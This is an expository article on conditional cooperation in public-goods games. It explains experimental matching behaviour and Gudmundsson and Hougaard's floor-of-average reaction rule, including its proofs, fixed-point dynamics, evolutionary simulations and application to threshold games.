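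The most striking result comes from SUBSTITUTES, where the typical close matcher's table was V-shaped. It followed the selfish optimum down to 7 and then the others' average up from there. A blind matcher's table would rise in a straight line, and a selfish player's would fall. A V-shaped table is hard to produce by accident, and it is unlikely to come from close matchers just giving the experimenters the rising answers they seemed to want.

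In rows below 7, Fallucchi and colleagues could not statistically distinguish close matchers from selfish participants or weak matchers. In every row above 7, close matchers differed from selfish participants. These two groups took about the same time to answer the control questions, averaging 115 and 113 seconds. Participants who invested about half their tokens regardless of what others invested averaged 201 seconds, which suggests that they were the ones confused by the game.

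To explain the close matchers, Fallucchi and colleagues use a model in which the others' average, G, sets a norm and players dislike falling short of it:

$$U_i = \begin{cases} \Pi_i - \rho\,(a_i - G)^2 & \text{if } a_i < G, \\ \Pi_i & \text{if } a_i \ge G. \end{cases}$$

Here Π is the player's earnings and ρ (rho) is the strength of the norm. In the linear game, the last token needed to match the average costs the player a net 60p but removes a penalty of ρ, so a player matches fully if ρ is above about 0.6. If the selfish optimum is already at or above G, there is no penalty, and the player chooses the optimum. This reproduces the V. A model in which people enjoy the act of giving does not naturally reproduce it, because the enjoyment would have to be absent up to exactly 7 tokens and then become strong.

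The norm model is less convincing for weak matchers. Fallucchi and colleagues fit them with a ρ between 0.015 and 0.03. But in the linear game, a player with a ρ of 0.03 would invest nothing until the others averaged 10 tokens, and then would invest 10 tokens less than their average. Weak matchers typically invest about half the average instead.

### What this suggests for a threshold game

None of these participants faced a provision threshold, so applying the results to threshold games is an inference. In the earlier example with four players, T = 12 and V = 8, suppose the other three each invest 2. A player who matches them brings the total to 8, loses 2 units and helps nobody. If the others each invest 3, matching brings the total to exactly 12 and everyone receives 8. If they each invest 4, they have already reached the target, and a player who matches them loses 4 units without benefiting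 anyone.

Fallucchi and colleagues conclude that close matchers match only when it helps the group, which would mean investing 0, 3 and 0 in these three cases. Their formula predicts otherwise, because the penalty for falling short of the average applies whether or not the investment helps the group. With ρ at 2, a player whose groupmates each invest 2 would incur a penalty of 8 for investing nothing, and so prefers to invest 2 units even though they are wasted. The same player would also match groupmates who each invest 4.

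The four games can't show which prediction is right, because an extra token raised the group's earnings in all of them. Participants could refuse to lower their contributions to match others' when this hurt everybody, but they never had to decide whether to raise them for no benefit. The Lausanne experiment with computerised groupmates is a closer test, because most participants there cooperated conditionally even though it benefited nobody. Some wasteful matching therefore seems likely in a threshold game, at least among people who don't fully understand the payoffs.

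The spread of the others' investments may matter too. Whether the other three players invest 3 each or 0, 4 and 5, the group is 3 units short of the target, and the fourth player gains 5 by supplying those units. Someone who matches the mean would do so in both cases, but someone who matches the minimum would invest nothing in the second, and the group would not get the good. Judging by Cheung's results, the unequal group is less likely to get its last 3 units. The effect is probably weaker than in Cheung's linear game, where players saved money by holding back, because here the fourth player would give up a gain of 5.

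## Matching the average, rounded down: the rule and its proof

The experiments measured how people respond to each other's investments, while Gudmundsson and Hougaard ask how a player should respond if everyone has to commit to a response in advance. In their model, each player chooses a reaction function, and a program then carries out a fixed point, which is a set of investments consistent with all of these functions. If there are several fixed points, they count each player's payoff at the best one.

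They concentrate on monotone reaction functions, under which a player never invests less because the others invest more. The floor-of-average rule is one of these:

$$R^*(a_{-i}) = \left\lfloor \frac{S}{n-1} \right\rfloor$$

Here a_{-i} is the list of the others' investments, S is their total, and the half-brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. In a group of four with a maximum investment of 5, a player who uses the rule invests nothing if the other three invest a total of 0 to 2 units, 1 if they invest 3 to 5, and so on. The player invests 5 only if all three others invest the maximum, for a total of 15.

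Gudmundsson and Hougaard give two arguments for the rule. First, they show that to meet two conditions for a sensible commitment, a player must match the average, rounded up or down. Second, they look for the investment that does the most for the group without exposing the player to a loss. This leads to rounding down, but only for a narrow range of λ.

### Doing at least as well as a conformist

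In this model, a norm is a monotone reaction function that all players use and that does not depend on which player invested which amount. A reaction function is norm-proof if, whatever norm the other players follow, a player using it does at least as well as they would by following that norm.

In the usual laboratory game, four players have 20 tokens each and λ = 0.4. Payoffs here exclude the endowment. Suppose the norm is "invest 10 if each of the others invests at least 10, and otherwise nothing". If all four players follow it, they can all invest 10, and each gains 0.4 × 40 − 10 = 6. Now replace one of them with a player who uses a different function.

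- A free-rider invests nothing, so the other three invest nothing either, and the free-rider gets 0.
- Someone who invests half the others' average would respond to three investments of 10 with 5. That is too little for the other three, who invest nothing, so this player also gets 0.
- Someone who would respond to three investments of 10 with 12 keeps the others investing, but gets only 0.4 × 42 − 12 = 4.8.

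Only a player who responds to 10, 10 and 10 with exactly 10 does as well as a conformist. The same argument works for any other amount from 1 to 20. When the others all invest zero, the relevant norm is "always invest nothing", and each token the player invests lowers their payoff by 0.6. A norm-proof player must therefore match the others whenever they all invest the same amount.

For a monotone function, this is also enough. Suppose four players follow the same norm and end up at a fixed point where Ann invests 4 and Bob invests 6. Ann sees Bob's 6, Bob sees Ann's 4, and both see the same two investments from the remaining players. The investments Ann sees are therefore at least as high as those Bob sees. Since they use the same monotone function, she must invest at least as much as he does, which contradicts the assumption. So players who share a norm always end up investing equal amounts.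 A player who matches equal investments can take any member's place without changing this equality, and earns what a conformist would earn.

Norm-proofness is a fairly modest requirement because it compares a player's gain with a conformist's, not with the highest gain possible. If the norm is "always invest 20", a conformist and a norm-proof player each gain 12, while a free-rider gains 24. Norm-proofness also applies only when all the other players follow one norm, so it guarantees nothing in most real groups, which will contain both conditional cooperators and free-riders.

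### Responding only to what affects one's own payoff

Many functions are norm-proof, including matching the minimum, the median or the average of the others' investments, since these are all equal when the others invest the same amount. Gudmundsson and Hougaard narrow the choice with a second condition, payoff consistency. If two combinations of the others' investments would give a player the same payoff as each other, whatever amount the player invested, the player must respond to both with the same investment.

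In the linear game, the others' investments affect a player's payoff only through their total. Investments of 2, 3 and 10 add up to 15, and so do 5, 5 and 5. In both cases a player who invests x gets 0.4 × (15 + x) − x. Payoff consistency rules out matching the minimum, because a player who did so would invest 2 in the first case and 5 in the second.

Neither condition alone rules out many functions. The table lists several simple functions for the linear game with four players. It shows which of the two conditions each function meets and what it prescribes when the others invest 2, 3 and 12, an average of about 5.67.

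| Reaction function | Norm-proof | Payoff consistent | Response to 2, 3 and 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always invest nothing | No | Yes | 0 |
| Invest half the average, rounded down | No | Yes | 2 |
| Match the minimum | Yes | No | 2 |
| Match the median | Yes | No | 3 |
| Match the average, rounded down | Yes | Yes | 5 |
| Match the average, rounded up | Yes | Yes | 6 |

Payoff consistency is the more debatable condition, because anyone who cares about fairness has a reason to distinguish between combinations with the same total. Wolff (2017), in *What are the equilibria in linear public-good experiments?*, makes this point about a three-player game with λ = 0.5. In that game, 236 participants stated how much they would invest in response to each of the 21 possible combinations of the other two players' investments. Wolff's example is a player who is averse to inequality, as in Ernst Fehr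 and Klaus Schmidt's model. If this player dislikes being ahead strongly enough, they invest 8 when the others invest 8 each, but nothing when the others invest 0 and 16.

Such a player does not necessarily violate payoff consistency. If "payoff" includes the discomfort of inequality, then 8 and 8 is not equivalent to 0 and 16, and the condition allows the player to treat them differently. But then the argument no longer leads to the average, because it requires players to count only their own money as payoff.

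Participants often fail the condition when payoffs are measured in money, as most did in the Groningen experiment. Hartig and colleagues found that people generally invested more when they saw each group member's contribution than when they saw only the average, especially if the contributions were similar. A payoff-consistent player would have no use for the extra information. The contribution table can't reveal this behavior, because everyone who fills it in has to answer in a payoff-consistent way.

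### Why the two conditions lead to the average

Theorem 5.3 in the revised paper states that, in the linear game, a monotone reaction function is norm-proof and payoff consistent exactly when it always gives the others' average, rounded either up or down. The proof has two cases, which are easiest to follow with four players.

If the others' total is divisible by three, as with 2, 3 and 10, replacing their investments with three equal ones, here 5, 5 and 5, would not change any payoff. Payoff consistency therefore requires the player to respond to both combinations in the same way. Norm-proofness requires the player to respond to 5, 5 and 5 with 5, so the player must also respond to 2, 3 and 10 with 5, which is the average.

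If the total is not divisible by three, the player can level the investments out as far as whole numbers allow. Investments of 0, 1 and 7 add up to 8, so the player must treat them like 2, 3 and 3. The player invests 2 when the others all invest 2, and 3 when they all invest 3. Because 2, 3 and 3 lies between these two cases and the function is monotone, the response must be 2 or 3, which is the average of about 2.67 rounded down or up.

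The same steps show that the player matches the average for any number of players n and any λ between 1/n and 1.

The theorem still allows many functions, because a player may round up at some averages and down at others. With four players, there are two possible fractional averages between any two neighbouring whole numbers, one third and two thirds above the lower number. A monotone function can round both down, round both up, or round only the larger one up. With 20 tokens this gives 3^20, or about 3.5 billion, functions, though no two of them differ by more than one token at any average. One of them rounds to the nearest whole number, which is the function used by a participant who matched every row of the contribution table that Fischbacher and colleagues designed.

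The original version of the paper, from June 2025, allowed only rounding down. It relied on the claim that when the others invest different amounts, a norm-proof player always invests strictly less than the highest of those amounts. The proof assumed that the player invests at least as much as the highest, but the contradiction arises only if the player invests more. Someone who rounds up in response to 2, 3 and 3 invests 3, which equals the highest, so there is no contradiction. The January 2026 revision allows rounding in either direction.

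Gudmundsson and Hougaard still recommend rounding down. In a group where everyone rounds up, a player can gain by holding back one unit, because the others will keep investing the maximum. Rounding up can also lose money. If the other three players invest 0, 0 and 1 tokens, a player who rounds up invests 1 and gets 0.4 × 2 − 1 = −0.2. With three or more players, always rounding up is safe only if λ is at least 0.5.

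The same two conditions give a different answer in the weakest-link game, where the others affect the player's payoff only through their minimum. A payoff-consistent player must therefore respond to 2, 3 and 10 as to 2, 2 and 2, and norm-proofness requires that response to be 2. Matching the minimum is thus the only norm-proof and payoff-consistent function, and it needs no rounding because the minimum is always a whole number. Croson and colleagues' participants made the same distinction between the two games.

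### Why the rule is safe

The maxmin payoff in the linear game is 0, so a reaction function is safe there if its user never loses money. A player who invests a_i when the others invest a total of S gets λ(S + a_i) − a_i, so the investment is safe when

$$\lambda (S + a_i) - a_i \ge 0, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad a_i \le \frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}\, S.$$

A player can thus safely invest up to a fixed multiple of the others' total. Since λ is greater than 1/n, the multiple λ/(1 − λ) is greater than 1/(n − 1). The others' average is S/(n − 1), so it never exceeds the safe limit, and rounding it down can only make the investment smaller. Hence

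$$R^*(a_{-i}) \le \frac{S}{n-1} \le \frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}\, S,$$

and the rule is safe for every group size, every maximum investment and every λ in the range.

This is because a player who invests no more than the others' average contributes at most 1/n of the total investment and gets back a fraction λ of it, which is more than 1/n. In a group of four with λ = 0.4, such a player contributes at most 25% of the total and receives 40%.

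A player who follows a rule that is safe in this sense avoids a loss but may still earn less than they could have. If the others invest 2, 3 and 3, a player who follows the rule invests 2 and gets 0.4 × 10 − 2 = 2. If the others' investments had been fixed at those amounts, the player could have invested nothing and received 3.2.

### The highest safe investment

Safety alone can't single out the floor-of-average rule, because always investing nothing is safe too. Gudmundsson and Hougaard therefore also require the reaction function to be welfare-maximising conditional on safe play. This means that, for every combination of the others' investments, it picks from the investments that are safe for the player the one that gives the group the highest total payoff. The group's total payoff is (nλ − 1) times the total investment. Because nλ is greater than 1, each extra unit benefits the group,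 so the function must pick the largest safe investment.

Theorem 5.4 states that the floor-of-average rule gives exactly this highest safe investment in high-risk games, where

$$\frac{1}{n} < \lambda < \frac{H}{nH - 1}.$$

The rule is already known to be safe, so it remains to show that investing even one unit more is not. Suppose a player invests a_i, and this is more than the rule prescribes. Because a_i is a whole number above the rounded-down average, it must also be above the average itself. The others' total is then less than (n − 1)a_i, and since that total is a whole number too, it is at most (n − 1)a_i − 1. The whole group therefore invests at most na_i − 1, and the player's payoff is at most

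$$\lambda (n a_i - 1) - a_i.$$

This is negative whenever λ is below a_i/(na_i − 1). That fraction falls as a_i rises, so its minimum is H/(nH − 1), reached at the maximum investment, H. If λ is below this minimum, any investment above the rule's loses money, whatever the others invest.

The upper limit on λ can't be relaxed. Suppose λ is at least H/(nH − 1) and all the other players invest the maximum, H, except one, who invests H − 1. Under the rule, the player invests H − 1, but could invest H without losing anything. The group would then be better off, so the rule would no longer maximise welfare.

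### How much this covers

The window is very narrow. With four players, its width depends on the maximum investment as follows.

| Maximum investment H | Values of λ for which Theorem 5.4 holds | Share of the range from 0.25 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 to 0.333 | 11% |
| 5 | 0.25 to 0.263 | 1.8% |
| 20 | 0.25 to 0.253 | 0.4% |
| 100 | 0.25 to 0.2506 | 0.08% |

The result depends on the size of the smallest unit players can invest. Dividing each of 20 tokens into five smaller ones shrinks the window by about four fifths, although it changes nothing important about the project. If players could invest any fraction of a token, the window would disappear.

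Players also gain very little from cooperation in games inside the window. If everyone invested all 20 of their tokens, each player's earnings would rise from 20 to about 20.25 at most, compared with 32 in the usual laboratory game. Over-investing is so risky inside the window because the gain from full investment is less than λ, the amount each player loses when somebody else holds back a single token.

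At λ = 0.4 the rule is still safe, but it requires much less than the highest safe investment. The multiple λ/(1 − λ) is 2/3, so a player can safely invest up to two thirds of the other three players' total, which is twice their average. If the others invest 8 tokens each, the player can safely invest up to 16, while the rule requires only 8.

| Player's investment | Player's payoff | Payoff of each other player | Group total |
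|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.6 | 1.6 | 14.4 |
| 8 (the rule) | 4.8 | 4.8 | 19.2 |
| 16 (the highest safe investment) | 0 | 8 | 24 |
| 20 | −2.4 | 9.6 | 26.4 |

A player who applied the welfare criterion strictly would invest 16 and give up the entire gain from the project, while the other players earned 8 each. At λ = 0.75, the value in the Prague experiment, the safe limit is nine times the others' average. So Theorem 5.4 does not explain why anyone should match the average in the games experimenters usually run, and the case for matching there depends on norm-proofness and payoff consistency.

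The proof supports a broader conclusion if players are unsure of λ. Suppose a player knows only that λ lies between 1/n and 1, and wants to be safe at every value in between. An investment above the others' average would lose money if λ were close enough to 1/n, so the floor-of-average rule gives the most that the player can safely invest. Of the billions of functions that Theorem 5.3 allows in the laboratory game, this rule is the only one that is safe at every λ, because any other function rounds up somewhere and so exceeds the average. For a joint project whose return nobody knows precisely, this seems a better reason to round down than Theorem 5.4.

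The window is widest when each player can only invest one unit or nothing. The average of the others' investments is then below 1 unless all of them invest, so the floor-of-average rule becomes "invest only if everyone else does", which is the same as matching the minimum. In a group of four, Theorem 5.3 also allows two other functions: investing if at least two of the others do, and investing if at least one does. Each of the three functions is the highest safe response for some values of λ. When λ is below 1/3, investing is safe only if all three others invest. From 1/3 up to 1/2, two others are enough, and from 1/2 upwards, one is enough. At λ = 0.4, a player following the floor-of-average rule does not invest when only two others do, even though all three would come out ahead if the player joined them.

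### Whether it is the best choice

Gudmundsson and Hougaard acknowledge that the rule is not always the best strategic choice. They give the example of a group whose other members invest unconditionally, where the player would do better to free-ride. In the laboratory game, a player facing three people who always invest 20 tokens gains 12 by following the rule and 24 by investing nothing.

No reaction function can be best against every group. Compare the three unconditional investors with three players who invest 20 only if all the others do, and otherwise nothing. The best response to 20, 20 and 20 is to invest nothing against the unconditional investors, but 20 against the conditional ones, because otherwise they will not invest either. A reaction function has only one response to 20, 20 and 20, so it must do badly against one of these groups. Gudmundsson and Hougaard use a similar argument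 to show that no function is best against every opponent in a two-player weakest-link game.

They defend the rule on more modest grounds. It is simple and safe. A player who follows it never invests more than the others' average, so never earns less than the group's average, and free-rides when the others do. They also used a simulation that repeatedly replaced the least successful reaction functions with variants of the most successful ones. The surviving functions came close to the rule when the others' investments were high.

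## What happens when a whole group follows the rule

Suppose all four players in the usual laboratory game, with 20 tokens each and λ = 0.4, commit to the floor-of-average rule. This doesn't settle how much anyone invests, because each player has only said how they will respond to the others. If everybody invests 7, each player sees an average of 7 and invests 7, so this is a fixed point. The same is true of every other whole number of tokens from 0 to 20. These 21 fixed points are the only ones, because players who share a monotone reaction function always end up investing equal amounts.

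When everyone invests k tokens, each player gains 0.6k, not counting the endowment. Each player's gain at the 21 fixed points thus ranges from 0 to 12, and all players rank these points in the same order.

### Which fixed point the group reaches

Gudmundsson and Hougaard assume that each player judges a set of commitments by the fixed point that player likes best. In equilibrium, they also require a single fixed point that every player finds at least as good as any other. In this game, that is the point where everyone invests 20. They mention two alternatives: the players could agree in advance on how to select a fixed point, or the theory could describe the players' beliefs about which one will occur. Either could produce more equilibria.

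This assumption is important because four players who all invest nothing are also following the rule, just like four who all invest 20. A smart contract can make the assumption true. It starts with everyone investing the maximum, then applies the four players' reaction functions repeatedly until the investments stop changing. If the functions are monotone, investments never rise during this process, and it stops at the highest fixed point. For four players who follow the rule, it stops immediately, with everyone investing 20.

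A contract that started from zero and worked upwards would also stop at once, with everyone investing nothing. The rule would then not be an equilibrium, because a player who instead committed to investing 20 unconditionally would raise the other three players' investments to 18 each and gain 9.6 rather than 0.

Without a contract that sets their investments, people often miss the best fixed point, so a theory that assumes they will reach it is too optimistic. Wolff (2025), in *Predicting voluntary contributions by “revealed-preference Nash-equilibrium”*, had 152 participants fill in contribution tables for a two-player game with λ = 2/3. Each participant later saw a new partner's table, and the two then invested simultaneously. Two contribution tables, like two reaction functions, can have several fixed points. In the 50 cases where they did, 36% of participants chose the investment from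 the pair's best fixed point, which was the most popular one. Another 26% chose the investment from the lowest or the average fixed point, and 36% chose an amount that fitted none.

Most groups of real people don't have this choice. For the earlier three-player experiment, where λ was 0.5, Wolff computed the fixed points of every group that the participants could have formed. In 60% of the groups, the only fixed point was for everyone to invest nothing. Another 38% had several fixed points, and 21% had both the all-zero fixed point and one in which players invested at least 80% of their money on average. In two-player games, 57% of groups had several fixed points when λ was 0.75, and 31% did when it was 2/3.

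These fixed points predict behaviour fairly well, even though participants usually know nothing about each other's tables. In the experiment where partners did see the tables, the best fixed point correctly predicted the exact investment of 51% of participants. Predicting that everyone would invest nothing was right for 41%, and random guessing among the six possible amounts would be right for about 17%.

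### Why undercutting fails

Suppose the contract selects the highest fixed point and one player wants to gain at the expense of the three who follow the rule. It is enough to consider commitments to a constant amount, because any other reaction function also leads to some fixed point, which the player could reach by always investing the amount they invest there.

If the player always invests k and the other three invest x each, each of those three sees an average of (k + 2x)/3. This is at least x only if k is at least x, so the three can match k but never stay above it. If the player commits to 19, the others drop to 19 too, and the player gains 11.4 instead of the 12 from investing 20. Since the gain is 0.6k, the player does best by staying at 20.

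The result changes if the other three round differently. The table gives their investment at the highest fixed point and then the gain of the player who made the constant commitment.

| One player always invests | Others round down | Others round to nearest | Others round up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 each, gain 12.0 | 20 each, gain 12.0 | 20 each, gain 12.0 |
| 19 | 19 each, gain 11.4 | 20 each, gain 12.6 | 20 each, gain 12.6 |
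| 18 | 18 each, gain 10.8 | 19 each, gain 12.0 | 20 each, gain 13.2 |
| 17 | 17 each, gain 10.2 | 18 each, gain 11.4 | 19 each, gain 12.6 |
| 0 | 0 each, gain 0 | 1 each, gain 1.2 | 2 each, gain 2.4 |

When the others round up, a player gains by holding back one token, and with four players gains even more by holding back two. If one player invests 18, each of the others sees an average of 58/3, or about 19.3, and rounds it up to 20. The undercutter gains 13.2 and the others 11.2 each. If a second player does the same, the remaining two drop to 19 and each undercutter gains only 11.6, less than if neither had held back. Larger groups are more exposed to undercutting, because in a group of n players who round up, one player can hold back n − 2 tokens without the others reducing their investments.

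Participants who match every row of the contribution table round to the nearest token, which makes it possible to hold back one token. If they all committed to their tables, one of them could profitably contribute less than the rest.

Rounding down protects the group, but it also means that a single player who always invests nothing brings the other three down to nothing. Those three could gain 4 each by investing all their tokens, even without the fourth. Free-riders made up 16% of the participants in the six experiments that Fallucchi and colleagues pooled. If people committed to the tables they had filled in, about half of all randomly formed groups of four would include at least one free-rider.

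A selfish player who understood the commitments would have good reason not to free-ride, since free-riding would mean gaining 0 instead of 12. In the contribution-table experiments, free-riding had no such penalty because the others' investments were already fixed.

### Adjusting round by round

In most repeated experiments, nobody commits to anything. Players see what the others did and then choose again. If they apply the rule to the previous round, each player's next investment is

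$$a_i(t+1) = \left\lfloor \frac{1}{n-1} \sum_{j \ne i} a_j(t) \right\rfloor.$$

The calculation below applies the rule and three variants of it to four players who initially invest 5, 3, 2 and 2.

| Round | Rounded down | Not rounded | Rounded to nearest | Rounded up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5, 3, 2, 2 | 5, 3, 2, 2 | 5, 3, 2, 2 | 5, 3, 2, 2 |
| 1 | 2, 3, 3, 3 | 2.33, 3, 3.33, 3.33 | 2, 3, 3, 3 | 3, 3, 4, 4 |
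| 2 | 3, 2, 2, 2 | 3.22, 3, 2.89, 2.89 | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 4, 4, 4, 4 |
| 3 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2.93, 3, 3.04, 3.04 | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 4, 4, 4, 4 |

Under the rule, the total falls from 12 to 8 and then stays there, because each player rounds the average of the others' investments down to a whole number. This happens although no player wants to invest less than the others. Without rounding, the total remains 12 and the investments converge to 3 each. Rounding to the nearest whole number also brings everyone to 3, while rounding up raises the total to 16.

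With three or more players, the rule always leads to equal investments in the end, because the highest investment falls within two rounds whenever investments are unequal. Two players would swap amounts for ever. If players round to the nearest whole number, even a group of four may never reach equal investments. For example, players who start at 2, 2, 3 and 3 move to 3, 3, 2 and 2, and then back.

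Engineers have studied almost the same process in networks of computers that repeatedly average their numbers. *On Distributed Averaging Algorithms and Quantization Effects* (2007) proves that rounding down makes all the numbers equal in finite time, though possibly below the original average, and notes that rounding to the nearest whole number may never make them equal. The error from rounding down is small when the units are fine enough. The analogy isn't exact, because each computer includes its own number in the average and a player following the rule does not.

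Rounding down also makes it hard for the group to recover from mistakes. Suppose everyone is investing 10 and one player invests 9 for a single round. Two rounds later, everyone is investing 9, and they stay there. To raise the group from 10 to 11, one player would have to invest at least 16 for a round, since 15 would leave everyone back at 10. If the players rounded to the nearest token, the group would return to 10 in the round after the mistake.

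Rounding down is therefore the best of these rules for players who commit in advance, but it works poorly for players who adjust as they go. The contract avoids the downward drift because investments start out equal, so their average has no fraction to round down.

### Why investment declines in experiments

Investment also falls in repeated experiments, but rounding explains little or none of the decline. Fischbacher and Gächter had 140 participants fill in contribution tables and play ten rounds of the linear game, with new groups of four in every round. Before seeing each round's results, participants guessed the others' average investment. Investment began at about 8 tokens and fell by about 0.64 tokens per round.

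The average contribution table was close to a straight line:

$$\text{own investment} = 0.956 + 0.425 \times \text{average of the others}.$$

Someone with this table who expects the others to average 8 invests about 4.4. If everyone does so and then expects 4.4, they next invest about 2.8, and investments keep falling to about 1.7, where the table's investment equals the expected average. Real participants' investments fell more slowly. Their guesses lagged behind the others' actual investments because they gave a weight of about 0.57 to their previous guess and only 0.42 to what the others had just invested. They also invested somewhat more than their tables implied.

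To find the cause of the decline, Fischbacher and Gächter simulated the ten rounds with different kinds of players. When every player matched their guess exactly, investment stayed at about 8 tokens, whether the players expected the others to repeat their last investments or formed guesses as the participants had. When the players used the participants' tables instead, investment fell. The simulation that combined these tables with the participants' way of forming guesses followed the data closely.

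Free-riders weren't needed for the decline. Fischbacher and Gächter also gave every simulated player the same average table, and investment still fell at first much as it had with the real mixture of people. The mixture mattered mainly in the last rounds, when it made investment keep falling instead of levelling off. They conclude that cooperation declines because most people match imperfectly, and that free-riders only speed this up.

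The exact matchers did not round their investments. Rounding down would have lowered those investments only slightly. For example, four players who start at 20, 10, 2 and 0, an average of 8, and round down settle at 7 each after four rounds of following the rule. By comparison, participants' investments fell by almost six tokens over the ten rounds. When a group follows the rule and rounds down, its average investment falls a little while its members invest different amounts, then stays constant. If members instead invest 0.425 tokens for each token of the others' average, their investments keep falling until they are near the minimum.

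Some researchers attribute the decline more to learning, because they think many participants start out confused and gradually discover that investing costs them money. In *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022) point out that experiments usually show participants both the others' decisions and their own earnings, so the two explanations predict the same decline. They separated the two kinds of information in a study of 616 participants and concluded that learning matters more. *The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games* reports that participants learned to invest less even when their groupmates were computers playing at random, so disappointment with others' cooperation could not explain the drop.

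Learning is unlikely to be the full explanation either. Fischbacher and Gächter cite an experiment by the economist James Andreoni in which cooperation resumed after a restart, which shouldn't have happened if participants had simply learned that investing doesn't pay. The Zurich participants had also correctly answered ten questions about the payoffs before they began. Both causes probably contribute, and binding commitments would block both, because a player who has committed to a reaction function can't lower it later.

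Some groups sustain high contributions. *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths* (Papamichalis, Christakis and Fu, 2025) studied 2,591 villagers in Honduras who played ten rounds in fixed groups of five. Contributions soon separated into a high path and a low one, and players rarely changed paths afterwards. Groups in which about 60% of members contributed more than the norm in the early rounds were very likely to finish on the high path. The estimated response to the others' contributions in the previous round was close to one-for-one, much steeper than in the average contribution table from Zurich.

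If people respond one-for-one to others' investments, a group's starting point should have a lasting effect, as it does for exact matchers. But exact matching would let groups settle at any level, so it doesn't explain why they followed two distinct paths. Something else must have caused that split. Groups also dropped from the high path to the low one more often than they moved from low to high.

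### Whether the rule could spread

A group that follows the rule can do well, but this doesn't explain how such a group could arise among people who start by free-riding. Gudmundsson and Hougaard explored this question by simulating the laboratory game. They kept a list of 500 reaction functions, each of which gave an investment from 0 to 20 for every possible total of the others' investments, from 0 to 60. At the start, all 500 were free-riding functions.

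In each game, the computer drew four functions at random and paid them according to their highest fixed point. After every 10,000 games, it replaced the lowest-earning functions with copies of the most successful ones, changing some entries in the copies up or down by one token. Each run had 15,000 of these batches, so the 100 runs totaled 15 billion games.

At the end, 50,000 functions remained, 500 from each run. Their median investment matched the floor-of-average rule at every high total except 59. Three players see a total of 59 when the fourth has cut back from 20 to 19, so their response to it determines whether undercutting by one token benefits the player who does it.

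The simulation provides little evidence about how players should respond to low investments. Groups in the later batches mostly reached high investments, so selection rarely acted on the entries for totals below about 45, and these remained noisy. The simulation also covered only one group size and one value of λ, and allowed only monotone functions of the others' total.

Calculating payoffs at the highest fixed point matters even more. Suppose a function invests 1 when the others invest at least 3 in total, and otherwise nothing. It loses nothing against free-riders. A group of four copies has two fixed points, one where everybody invests 1 and one where nobody invests. At the higher one, each copy gains 0.6, which allows the function to spread. At the lower one, each copy earns the same as a free-rider, so selection favors neither. The simulation therefore shows what would evolve among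 players whose contract picks the highest fixed point, not what would evolve without such a contract.

*Conditional strategies and the evolution of cooperation in spatial public goods games* (Szolnoki and Perc, 2012) reports a similar result in a model where players interact only with their neighbours. Each player occupies a square on a grid and belongs to five overlapping groups of five. In each group, a player invests either one unit or nothing. Defectors never invest. Conditional cooperators invest if enough of the others in the group are willing to cooperate, and they differ in how many they require. Players tend to adopt the strategies of neighbours who earn more.

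In Szolnoki and Perc's model, the most cautious players invest only if all four others are willing to. The floor-of-average rule also requires everyone else to invest when the only choices are one unit or nothing. But Szolnoki and Perc's players count who is willing to invest, not who actually does, so five cautious players always invest together and the problem of choosing between two fixed points doesn't arise.

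Unconditional cooperators who faced only defectors died out unless each unit invested returned more than about 0.75 to every group member. The most cautious cooperators eliminated the defectors even when the return was barely above 0.2, the lowest value at which investing benefits a group of five. They surrounded the defectors and confined them to shrinking pockets. A cautious player invests nothing in the groups it shares with a neighbouring defector, so the defector gains nothing, but the cautious player still earns from cooperating with neighbours on the other side.

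Szolnoki and Perc argue that this can't work in a well-mixed population, where anyone can meet anyone, because cautious players would almost always have a defector in their group and would never invest. This seems too pessimistic if only these two types are present, because a cautious player then never earns less than a defector and earns more in the occasional group without defectors. If half the population is cautious, a cautious player's four groupmates are all cautious one time in 16. If only a tenth of the population is cautious, this happens one time in 10,000, so selection would still favour caution, but very weakly while it is rare. Gudmundsson and Hougaard's players also met at random, and matching spread among them.

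Both models assume that successful strategies spread by imitation, and the outcome depends on the details. In *Evolution of conditional cooperation in public good games*, Battu and Srinivasan (2020) model people who donate if enough others did so in the previous round. Battu and Srinivasan attribute the usual decline in cooperation to people copying the highest earners, and propose that people who also copy those with prestige may keep cooperating.

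Evidence from human players gives little support to the neighbourhood mechanism. *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale* had people play a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours on a grid. The grid did not increase cooperation, and participants showed no sign of copying their most successful neighbour. Between 25% and 45% of them almost always cooperated or almost always defected, whatever their neighbours did.

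## The rule in a game with a provision threshold

No published analysis appears to apply the floor-of-average rule to a threshold game. The calculations below use Gudmundsson and Hougaard's definitions and the earlier example. In that example, four players can each invest 0 to 5 units, and each receives V = 8 if their total investment reaches T = 12.

### Matching the average or filling the gap

As shown earlier, a selfish player fills the gap between the others' total and 12 if that is worth the cost, and otherwise invests nothing. A player who follows the rule ignores the gap and invests a third of the others' total, rounded down.

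| Others' total | The rule invests | Group total | Payoff under the rule | Selfish best reply | Payoff from best reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 0 | 0 to 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 to 5 | 1 | 4 to 6 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 2 | 8 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 2 | 9 | −2 | 5 | 3 |
| 8 | 2 | 10 | −2 | 4 | 4 |
| 9 | 3 | 12 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 10 | 3 | 13 | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| 11 | 3 | 14 | 5 | 1 | 7 |
| 12 to 14 | 4 | 16 to 18 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
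| 15 | 5 | 20 | 3 | 0 | 8 |

The two agree only when the others invest 9 or almost nothing. In all other cases the rule does worse, so there would be no reason to follow it if the others' investments were already fixed.

Filling the gap works badly as a commitment, however. If all four players commit to it, all 125 exact splits are fixed points, and each player prefers those in which they invest nothing. An equilibrium requires a fixed point that everyone likes best, so there is no equilibrium here. Gap-fillers are also easy to exploit. A player who commits to investing nothing can leave the other three to invest 4 each, and gains 8.

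If all four follow the rule instead, the fixed points are the six outcomes in which everyone invests the same amount, from 0 to 5. Of these, 3 each gives every player the highest payoff, 5. No player can gain by investing less, because the other three never settle above that player's investment, and the group then misses the target. A player who always invests 2 ends up with −2, and one who always invests nothing ends up with 0. So 3 each is an equilibrium, and it is also socially optimal. In this example, matching solves the problem of how to divide the investment by ruling out the 124 unequal splits.

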